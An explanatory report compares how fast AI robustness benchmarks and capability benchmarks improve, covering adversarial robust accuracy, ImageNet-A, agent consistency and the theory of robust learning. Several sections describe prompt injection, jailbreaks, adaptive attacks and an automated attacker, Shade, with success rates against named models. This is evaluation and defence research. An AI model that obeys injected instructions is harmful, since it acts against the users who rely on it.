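# Why robustness benchmarks improve more slowly than capability benchmarks

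## What capability and robustness benchmarks measure

AI systems have improved quickly on tests of what they can do, and much more slowly on some tests of whether they can still do it under attack or in changed conditions. For example, researchers compare image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. By 2024 the best classifiers were right on almost 100% of its test images. On copies of those images that a search program had altered slightly, the best score was about 74%, as Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). The model with that score, trained specifically to withstand such changes, got 93.68% of the unaltered images right, several points below the best ordinary classifier.

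### Average accuracy and robust accuracy

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, so that anyone can compare one system with another. A capability benchmark scores average success. The items might be photographs to label, exam questions to answer or software faults to repair. Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th input, $y_i$ for its correct answer, $n$ for the number of items and $f$ for the system. Then

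$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i) = y_i\right]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A robustness benchmark tests whether success survives something: attack, changed data, faults or rewording. For attacks on image classifiers the usual score is robust accuracy, and its formula differs from the one above in a single place. Let $\Delta$ be the perturbation set, meaning all the changes to an input that the attacker may make. Then

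$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i\right]$$

The minimum equals 1 only if the system answers correctly for every change in $\Delta$, so a single failure gives the item a score of 0. In the most common perturbation set for CIFAR-10, the attacker can change every colour value in the image by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers choose limits of this size so that the correct label should stay the same.

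Take ten images, of which a classifier labels nine correctly. Its accuracy is 90%. Suppose that for three of those nine some allowed change produces a wrong answer. Six images survive, and robust accuracy is 60%. (The tenth image counts against both scores, because leaving an image alone is also an allowed change.)

Now suppose that only one in a thousand allowed changes to each of the three weak images causes an error. Testing the classifier with random changes would give an accuracy of about 89.97%, and the tester might reasonably conclude that small changes hardly matter. Robust accuracy would still be 60%. Because a system can score badly in the worst case even when random changes almost never cause errors, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, describes robustness as a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance". The guidelines add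 that worst-case testing is useful even where an attacker is unlikely, as with the vision system of a self-driving car, because a deliberate search can expose failures that ordinary testing would miss.

Nobody can compute that figure exactly for a realistic model. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, point out that for the standard perturbation sets the calculation is NP-hard (no known method does it efficiently in general) even for a neural network with one layer. Testers therefore run an attack, a procedure that searches $\Delta$ for a change that causes an error, and count the images on which it finds none. The result is an upper bound. If the attack finds only two of the three weak images in the toy example, the tester will report 70%. Mathematical certificates can supply a lower bound, but it is often far too low. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating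 Against Weak Attacks* (2018) therefore treats a score against any fixed attack as a proxy for the true risk, informative only to the extent that the attack would find failures where they exist. Testers can measure ordinary accuracy on the ten images exactly, by running the model and counting the nine right answers.

### Attacks, defences and the standard leaderboard

A fixed attack is the same procedure run against every model, while an adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence under test. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe a process in which the defender specifies the defence completely before the attacker builds an attack, using everything known about the defence and staying within the agreed perturbation set. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues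 (2020) tested thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences with adaptive attacks and reduced the measured accuracy of every one, although almost all of the original papers had already included some adaptive testing. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own.

This makes it hard to build a leaderboard, since a fair ranking needs the same test for every entry. As a compromise, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four search procedures that the tester doesn't need to tune. Three use the model's internal calculations and the fourth uses only its outputs. Each procedure runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, so an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Combining procedures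 can help even when none is very strong alone. If one breaks the first and second weak images of the toy example and another breaks the second and third, each alone would give 70%, but together they give the correct 60%. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

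RobustBench is the public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 and two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Croce and colleagues fixed the perturbation sets in advance and excluded models that give the search no gradient to follow, answer partly at random, or run their own optimisation while answering. Such designs often make standard attacks fail without making the model more robust. The leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive attacks, and AutoAttack raises a warning when its output-only procedure beats the three that use the model's internals, a sign that something is interfering with those three. The developers of the model that prompted this warning had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack measured 18.5%, and a simple adaptive attack lowered it to 7.4%. By July 2026, Bunzel (2026) could draw on 186 robust models from the leaderboard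 for *VanillaBench*, the best of which scored 75.28% on the main CIFAR-10 test.

The method behind those models is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs generated against that same model. In symbols, developers look for the parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\left(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\right)\right]$$

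where $L$ measures how wrong an answer is and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data. The inner maximum is an attack: for each training image, find the allowed change that makes the current model most wrong. The outer minimum then adjusts the model to do better on the changed image. Each adjustment moves the weak points, so the attack has to run again at every step, and this makes adversarial training several times as expensive as ordinary training.

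### Attack success rate in language models

Text has no agreed counterpart to the limit of 8 colour steps. An attacker on a chatbot can write nearly anything, and testers usually report an attack success rate:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{attacks that succeed}}{\text{attacks tried}}$$

In the toy example, the model classified nine of the ten images correctly before the attack, and the attack succeeded on three of those nine, a rate of 33%. This rate and the robust accuracy of 60% do not add up to 100% because robust accuracy is measured over all ten images, including the one the model had already misclassified.

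Two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections, dominate this literature. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer a request its developer trained it to refuse, and the attacker is normally the user. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent (a system that takes actions such as sending messages or running programs) will read, in order to make the agent act against its user's wishes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, traces prompt injection to the way applications combine trusted instructions and untrusted text in a single input.

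*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how much the reported attack success rate depends on the tester's choices. CAISI tested agents built on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing prompt injection succeeded 11% of the time, while attacks that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time on user tasks set aside for testing.

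The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Testers who allow $k$ attempts usually count an item as broken if any of them succeeds. CAISI measured an average success rate over five malicious tasks of 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every task had been equally vulnerable and every attempt independent, at least one of 25 attempts would have succeeded practically every time. The average probably reached only 80% because some tasks were much harder to bring about than others, and CAISI's results for individual tasks do vary widely.

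The unit of counting can change the measured success rate. CAISI also helped to analyse a public competition in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attack attempts on 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, so the attack success rate is 100% when counted by model but in the low single digits when counted by attempt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparing rates that do not measure the same thing.

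### Robustness without an opponent

Much of what researchers call robustness involves no attacker. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey of the field, separates adversarial robustness from "natural" robustness, and more recent work on agents also covers stability from one run to the next.

A spam filter needs adversarial robustness. Senders can see which messages get through, and they rewrite the others until those get through as well.

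Distribution shift is a difference between training data and test data that no attacker has chosen. For example, a program that learned to read X-rays at one hospital may do worse on images from another hospital's machine. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes distribution shift as training in a source environment and deploying in a different target environment. Benchmarks for it normally measure accuracy on the new data. RobustBench has a separate leaderboard of this kind for images with common corruptions. It averages over types and severities of corruption, whereas the adversarial leaderboards take the worst case.

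A customer who writes "end my plan" wants the same thing as one who writes "cancel my subscription", and an agent that serves only one of them lacks consistency. The example comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, who leave attacks out of their study altogether. For rewording, and for faults such as a tool that times out, they divide accuracy under the altered conditions by accuracy under normal ones and cap the result at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% when tools fail would score 0.75. (They file these measures under "robustness" and keep the word "consistency" for repeated runs.) For repeated runs they estimate the success rate $\hat{p}_t$ on each of $T$ tasks and compute

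$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat{p}_t - 1\right)^2$$

Two agents can have the same average accuracy of 50% but differ in consistency. One always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, so its consistency score is 1. The other solves every task half the time, so its score is 0. A user could plan around the first agent's failures but not the second's.

There are reasons to expect these properties to improve at different speeds. Developers can collect X-ray images from more hospitals until the unfamiliar case becomes an ordinary one, and the hospitals' machines don't change in response to a better program. Spammers do respond to a better filter, which they can study in turn. Consistency is tied arithmetically to accuracy in a way that robust accuracy is not, because an agent that solves every task on every run must have a consistency score of 1. At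 lower levels of accuracy, consistency can fall as accuracy rises. If an agent goes from solving each task 10% of the time to solving it 50% of the time, its consistency score drops from 0.64 to 0.

### Three explanations for slow progress

The structural explanation for slower progress on robustness is that good worst-case performance against an opponent is harder to achieve than good average performance, because a defender must handle every allowed change while an attacker needs only one that works. Vassilev and colleagues list related difficulties among the field's main challenges, including theoretical results which imply that fully robust systems may be impossible without further assumptions.

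According to the measurement explanation, the gap comes largely from how people build and score robustness tests. For example, attacks get stronger while the benchmark's name stays the same, and similar scores may measure different things.

According to the effort explanation, robustness lags unless developers target it. If this is right, slow progress on a robustness benchmark mainly reflects how little work has gone into the property it measures, and scores should rise once developers train for it.

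## How fast scores on each kind of benchmark have risen

The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a capability benchmark, rose from 8% to 74.2% in 22 months. Specialists in fields from classics to mathematics wrote its 2,500 questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported the 8% in *Humanity's Last Exam*, the paper that introduced the benchmark in January 2025. The latest score comes from *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which Anthropic published when it released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

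Two things make the rise look steeper than it was. Phan and colleagues tried each proposed question on the leading models of the day and rejected the ones those models could answer, which kept the first score low. Fable 5.2 also had tools, such as web search, that the models in the paper lacked. A fairer starting point may be the 26.6% that OpenAI reported in February 2025 for Deep Research, an agent that could search the web. The rise from that score is still 48 percentage points in 21 months.

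### A common scale for capability

A single benchmark is informative for only a short time, because at first every model scores near zero and later every good model scores near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\left(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\right)$$

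where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when the two are equal. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores climb around that point. They then looked for the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models. Few models had taken every test, but each had taken at least four, and this overlap ties the tests together.

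On this scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly in a straight line, even though the fit used no dates. GPT-4 (March 2023) was rated 1.60 and GPT-5 (August 2025) 2.65. The same gain raises scores by different amounts on different tests. For WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning to which Ho and colleagues assigned a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, the formula predicts 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. For an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 3, it predicts 18% and 84%. Scores should rise fastest when the best models are near the middle of the percentage range. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has been in or near the middle for years, so the percentage scale does not easily explain its slow rise.

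Epoch AI, the research institute where Ho works, publishes an updated version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150 by definition. In *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), Epoch AI reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous high of 169. The gain of 24 points over GPT-5 took 15 months, a rate of about 19 points a year, compared with about 14 in the earlier trend. The index has no maximum, so it can't saturate as a percentage score can.

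Ho and colleagues accept that no single number describes a model fully. Several Claude models, for example, scored higher on a software benchmark than their overall capability index predicted, and lower on one that uses images. But the index fits scores well on most benchmarks with plenty of data. If robustness were just another part of this general capability, robustness scores would rise along the same kind of curve as the index increased.

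### Saturation and stagnation

A score can stop rising because models have mastered the task or because they are all stuck. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases. It describes a benchmark as saturated when nobody can reliably tell the top models apart and they are close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the top models are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated.

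They measured this on 60 text benchmarks, most of which had appeared in at least five reports from major developers. Let $s_1$ be the best score on a benchmark, $s_5$ the fifth best and $n$ the number of test items. The index is

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}_\Delta}, \qquad \text{SE}_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

$R$ compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the gap that chance alone might produce. When the top models' scores are close together, $R$ is small and $S$ is close to 1. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a gap of 0.010. The standard error is 0.034, so $R$ is 0.30 and $S$ is 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gap was 11.4 percentage points, which gives an $R$ of 1.23 and an $S$ of 0.22.

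Akhtar and colleagues found an $S$ of at least 0.7, which they count as high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. That count depends heavily on their formula for the standard error, which divides by $\sqrt{n}$ instead of the textbook $n$ so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. With the textbook version, $S$ for MATH-500 would drop from 0.92 to about 0.14. When Akhtar and colleagues applied the textbook version to the whole set, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same band, out of five. The ranking therefore seems more reliable than the figure of 29.

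The 29 also mix saturated benchmarks with stagnant ones, because $S$ does not account for how high the scores are. LiveBench, a regularly updated set of questions, has an $S$ of 0.99 although the best models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as probable stagnation.

A benchmark's age and size were the two most consistent predictors of whether it stayed useful. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, although the simple trend with age was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more test items were less saturated, partly because a larger $n$ shrinks the standard error and so lowers $S$ for any given gap. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of a similar age. Keeping the test questions secret made no measurable difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks did so. Whether models chose from a list of answers or wrote their own also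 made no measurable difference.

None of the study's 60 benchmarks appears to be a robustness benchmark, in the sense of testing models under attack or on altered inputs. The closest are ANLI, for which people wrote items meant to fool the language models of 2019, and AIR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse risky requests. The study therefore shows how often scores bunch at the top on capability benchmarks, and there is no matching survey of robustness benchmarks.

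### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2019

RobustBench has the longest consistent record for adversarial robustness. Its standard attack suite and its limit of 8 colour steps have stayed the same since 2020, so scores from different years are roughly comparable.

| End of | Best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 66.6% |
| 2022 | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 71.07% |
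| 2024 | 75.28% |
| July 2026 | 75.28% |

The first figure predates the leaderboard and comes from Croce and Hein, who ran AutoAttack on a model from 2019. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues set the current record in *MeanSparse* (2024) by modifying the model from Bartoldson and colleagues. Their score was still the highest when Bunzel analysed the leaderboard in July 2026.

Over the five years to the end of 2024, the record on CIFAR-10 rose by about 16 percentage points, or three a year. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by about 36 points a year. Stronger attacks can't explain the slow rise on CIFAR-10, because almost every entry faced the same attack. The standstill since 2024 is harder to interpret, because the scores alone don't show whether the problem is hard or people have stopped working on it.

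### ImageNet-A

Scores on one benchmark from the robustness literature, ImageNet-A, rose about as fast as those on the capability benchmarks. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, which first appeared in 2019, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2021) built it around 200 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They downloaded new photographs of these classes from websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, discarded every one that a standard classifier, ResNet-50, labelled correctly, and picked 7,500 clear images by hand from the rest. In one of these unaltered photographs, the classifier mistook a squirrel for a sea lion.

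Other classifiers of the time failed on the same images. DenseNet-121, which had not been used to select them, got about 2% right. Less than two years later, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) reported 77% for CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. In May 2022, *CoCa* (Yu, Wang et al.) reported 90.2%.

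Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A by deliberately searching for failures, as an attack does, but they searched only once, against a network designed in 2015, and then kept the resulting set fixed. If someone filtered new photographs through CoCa in the same way, CoCa would score 0% on the resulting set by construction. RobustBench instead repeats the search for every model that enters. Humanity's Last Exam began much like ImageNet-A, with questions that the models of the time could not answer, and its scores rose rapidly in much the same way.

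### Prompt injection in 2026

Scores on prompt-injection tests have improved quickly at one developer and barely at another. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on an early test by the security firm Gray Swan, an attacker with ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a July report on tests of that model, explains that the company retired one of its regular prompt-injection benchmarks because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

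Gray Swan built a harder replacement benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several developers. In July it had 28 scenarios, in which a successful attack would do irreversible harm, such as deleting data or leaking private files. The testers took its 1,130 attacks from a public competition, choosing ones that worked on many models. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results on an enlarged version.

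| Model | July version | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | | 9.2% |

The figures are attack success rates within 15 attempts, so lower is better. Anthropic cut its rate by almost two thirds from one Opus model to the next. OpenAI's rate hardly changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, which is higher than the success rate within 15 attempts against Opus 5.

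These OpenAI figures come from a competitor's report. The test conditions probably didn't favour Anthropic, because its models ran in July without extra safeguards, while other companies' public services may have had some. OpenAI has published less that could be used to check the figures. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.2, had no comparable figures on how defences hold up under sustained attack.

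The July and September columns of the table aren't directly comparable, because the test conditions changed between them. Opus 5 went from 2.0% to 4.8% although the model was the same. In that time, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic had also begun requiring outside testers to leave its misuse filters on, and the filters pass some requests to the older Opus 4.8. Comparing Opus 5's 2.0% in July with Fable 5.1's 1.0% in September would understate the difference between the models, which was nearly fivefold on the September version.

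Anthropic's tests of agents that use a web browser show the same problem on a larger scale. In an earlier test, the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 without safeguards was 8.0%. On the July test, the rate was 31.5% against the newer Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5. Opus 4.8 was probably not four times worse than Opus 4.5, since the two tests used different attacks and environments. The July results also give little sign that robustness follows from general capability. The rate was 29.7% against Claude Mythos 5, which is at least as capable as Opus 5 overall, and 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5, from Anthropic's cheaper line.

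The largest change in scores came from using a stronger attacker. Gray Swan's program Shade learns to find prompt injections by practising on the test scenarios. In the September tests of coding agents, it made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and 90.93% of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded on the same scenarios. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, since real attackers can't usually practise on the exact situation they will face. The stronger version succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1, but all the successes came through requests that the filters had passed to Opus 4.8, rather than the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

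### Which robustness scores lag

Percentage points are a poor way to compare these benchmarks because their starting scores differ so much. The last column below therefore gives the percentage drop in the failure rate between the first and latest scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the share of questions answered wrongly fell from 92% to 25.8%, a 72% drop.

| Benchmark | First score | Latest score | Time between | Failures removed |
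|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2%, with tools (November 2026) | 22 months | 72% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 (August 2025) | 174 (November 2026) | 15 months | no maximum |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 65.9% (end of 2020) | 75.28% (July 2026) | 5½ years | 28% |
| ImageNet-A | about 2% (July 2019) | 90.2% (May 2022) | 34 months | 90% |
| Prompt injection, July version, Claude Opus | 5.5% (Opus 4.8) | 2.0% (Opus 5) | one release | 64% |
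| Prompt injection, July version, GPT | 20.8% (GPT-5.5) | 20.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | one release | 4% |

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the reliability of AI agents lag by all of these measures, while accuracy on ImageNet-A does not lag by any of them. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' reliability had improved only slightly while their capability rose.

It is harder to say how quickly scores on prompt injection have risen. Against a fixed collection of attacks, Anthropic's models have improved as quickly as models have on many capability benchmarks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same as its predecessor, though that comparison covers only one release. In the September coding tests, the stronger version of Shade succeeded in 19.47% of attempts against Sonnet 5, the most robust model tested, when the model had no extra safeguards. The weaker version had succeeded against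 Sonnet 5 in 0.3% of attempts. There is no trend yet for the stronger version, but Anthropic plans to make it the company's main coding test, so results from later models should show one.

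## The case that facing an opponent makes robustness harder

### Rare failures and the worst case

Rare failures barely change an average, but a single one decides a worst case. Suppose an attacker can try 10,000 different changes to an image, and each has the same small, independent chance $e$ of causing an error. The image survives all of them with probability

$$(1-e)^{10{,}000} \approx \exp(-10{,}000\,e)$$

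| Changes that cause an error | Average accuracy | Images that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.90% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 99.95% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 99.975% | 8% |
| 1 in 8,000 | 99.988% | 29% |
| 1 in 16,000 | 99.994% | 54% |

Moving from the first row to the second halves the error rate, yet the attacker still breaks more than 99% of the images.

This sum can overstate or understate a real attack's chance of success. Similar changes tend to succeed or fail together, so 10,000 attempts are less likely to produce an error than 10,000 independent ones would be. But a real attack uses the model's own calculations to move towards an error, rather than choosing changes at random, and it has far more than 10,000 changes to choose from. Under the standard CIFAR-10 limit, each of an image's 3,072 colour values can be set to up to 17 levels, which allows more than $10^{3{,}700}$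 combinations.

Results for classifiers trained in the ordinary way look much like the top rows of the table. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues trained one that labelled 93.81% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and 0% of the attacked copies. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, they added dropout, a standard technique for helping a network do well on new data. Dropout cut the ordinary error rate by a fifth, from 4.15% to 3.34%, but robust accuracy fell from 2.66% to 1.52%.

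More accurate models can even be easier to break. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and fitted a formula for the size of the change needed to fool one:

$$\text{size} = \left[4.3\,\ln(1-\text{accuracy}) + 8.5\right]\times 10^{-2}$$

Going from 60% to 80% accuracy halves the error rate and, according to the formula, cuts the change needed to fool a classifier by about two thirds. The trend shows that years of progress on ImageNet had not made classifiers harder to fool as a side effect. It doesn't prove that accuracy itself made them fragile, because the 18 models also differed in design.

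### How many examples a robust classifier needs

Robustness may also require more training data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied an artificial problem simple enough to solve on paper. There are two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and each input is a list of $d$ numbers:

$$x = y\,\theta + \text{noise}$$

Here $\theta$ is a fixed pattern whose entries are about 1 in size, and the noise in each number has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of roughly a constant times $d^{1/4}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, $d = 3{,}072$ and $d^{1/4}$ is about 7, so any single number is mostly noise.

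One example is still enough to reach 99% ordinary accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label, keeps the result as a template $w$, and assigns a new input to class $+1$ if it correlates positively with $w$. This works because the noise largely cancels over thousands of numbers while the pattern adds up.

An attacker can exploit the noise left in the template. If the attacker may shift each number by up to $\varepsilon$, the best attack shifts every one in the direction that hurts the score, which lowers it by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Noise makes the entries $|w_i|$ large even though it carries no information about the class. Averaging $n$ examples shrinks the noise in the template to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The attacker can then lower the score by roughly $\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, while the pattern contributes about $d$, so the classifier becomes safe at around

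$$n \approx \varepsilon^2\sigma^2 \approx \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

The factor $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 450 for an ImageNet photograph with 200,000 numbers, before constants and the factor $\varepsilon^2$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, any method has a robust error of almost 50%, which a classifier could match by giving the same answer every time. (For very small $\varepsilon$, below about $d^{-1/4}/4$, one example is still enough.)

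The proof needs only one fixed change per class, which the attacker can choose without seeing the classifier. In this model, then, the extra difficulty comes from requiring good worst-case performance and doesn't depend on the opponent adapting.

The result depends heavily on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed a problem in which every number is either $+1$ or $-1$. Rounding each number to the nearer of the two removes a small attack completely, so one example is again enough. MNIST resembles this problem because its images of handwritten digits are almost purely black and white, and models had already reached about 90% robust accuracy on it by 2018. On CIFAR-10, the best model of the time labelled 87% of ordinary test images correctly but only 47% of attacked ones, although its robust accuracy on the training images was about 50 percentage points higher.

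Yang and colleagues measured a similar gap two years later. Their adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 93% on CIFAR-10's training images and 44% on its test images. Dropout narrowed the gap for every adversarial training method they tried it on, and it raised one method's robust test accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%. A shortage of examples would produce a gap like this, and *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the amount of training data matters greatly for robust classifiers.

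The extra examples don't all need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error into two parts. One depends on whether the model's answers are correct, and the other on whether they stay the same under attack. Developers can measure the second part without labels. For the Gaussian problem above, *Robust Alignment* (2026) calculates that about $\sqrt{d}$ unlabelled examples close the gap. Developers still have to collect these examples, but unlabelled images are much cheaper to collect than labelled ones.

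Two theoretical results seem at first to contradict Schmidt and colleagues. Montasser's *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) and Hanneke and Shaeiri's *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) independently prove that if some available model makes no robust errors, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. This holds whatever changes the attacker may make. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove the same for problems where no such model exists.

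These guarantees cover every possible distribution of the data. They depend on the VC dimension $v$, the largest number of inputs that the available models can label in every possible way. For the linear classifiers that work in the Gaussian problem, $v$ is 3,072 when inputs are the size of a CIFAR-10 image. The general guarantee therefore requires thousands of examples, with or without an attacker. Schmidt and colleagues had found an unusually easy problem, on which ordinary learning succeeds with one example and robust learning needs more. The results are compatible, and together they suggest that robust learning needs extra data for some kinds of data but not for all.

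Both methods in the 2026 results also need extra computation. A single robustly trained model can fail however much data it gets, even when $v = 1$, so both methods train many models on random parts of the data and take a majority vote. Montasser proved that some classes of model require at least $2^{v+1}-1$ training runs, which is 2,047 for $v = 10$, and that extra data cannot reduce this number. Ordinary learning needs only three runs. For linear classifiers and many other natural classes, far fewer than $2^{v+1}-1$ runs are enough. But the theorems assume that each run finds the best possible robust fit to its training examples, and adversarial training only approximates that.

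Much of the difficulty may come from requiring a model to handle every change an opponent is allowed to make to an input, rather than almost every change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a case in which a learner that is permitted to fail on a small share of the allowed changes needs no more examples than ordinary learning, but one that must handle all of them can need arbitrarily many more.

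### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Even unlimited data might not help if the most useful features are also the easiest to manipulate. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with one strongly predictive feature and many weakly predictive ones. The strong feature is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is a random number with standard deviation 1 and mean $\eta$ for one class and $-\eta$ for the other, where $\eta$ is small.

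With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature is almost useless. But the average of all the weak features has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class more than 99% of the time. To beat the strong feature's 95% accuracy, a classifier has to use the weak features. However, an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move all the weak features from one class's average to the other's while hardly changing the strong feature.

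Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this example a classifier with an ordinary error rate of $\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

where $p$ is the reliability of the strong feature. For $p = 0.95$, 99% ordinary accuracy limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both.

The 19% limit arises because no classifier can distinguish certain attacked inputs from unattacked ones. When the strong feature is right and the attacker has reversed the weak ones, the input looks exactly like an unattacked input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Such unattacked inputs make up 5% of their class, so a classifier with a total error rate of 1% can get at most a fifth of them wrong. Because the wrong answer for those inputs is the right answer for the attacked ones, the classifier under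 attack is right on at most a fifth of the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right, which is 19%.

More data doesn't change this limit, because it follows from the data distribution. But the training method matters a great deal. In a version of the same example, ordinary training gives a linear classifier more than 99% ordinary accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives it 95% on both.

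The example depends on classes that overlap. Yang and colleagues checked whether classes overlap in real image collections by finding the closest pair of images with different labels. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one colour value, given below on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Dataset | Size of attack | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes |
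|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
| SVHN | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 57 |

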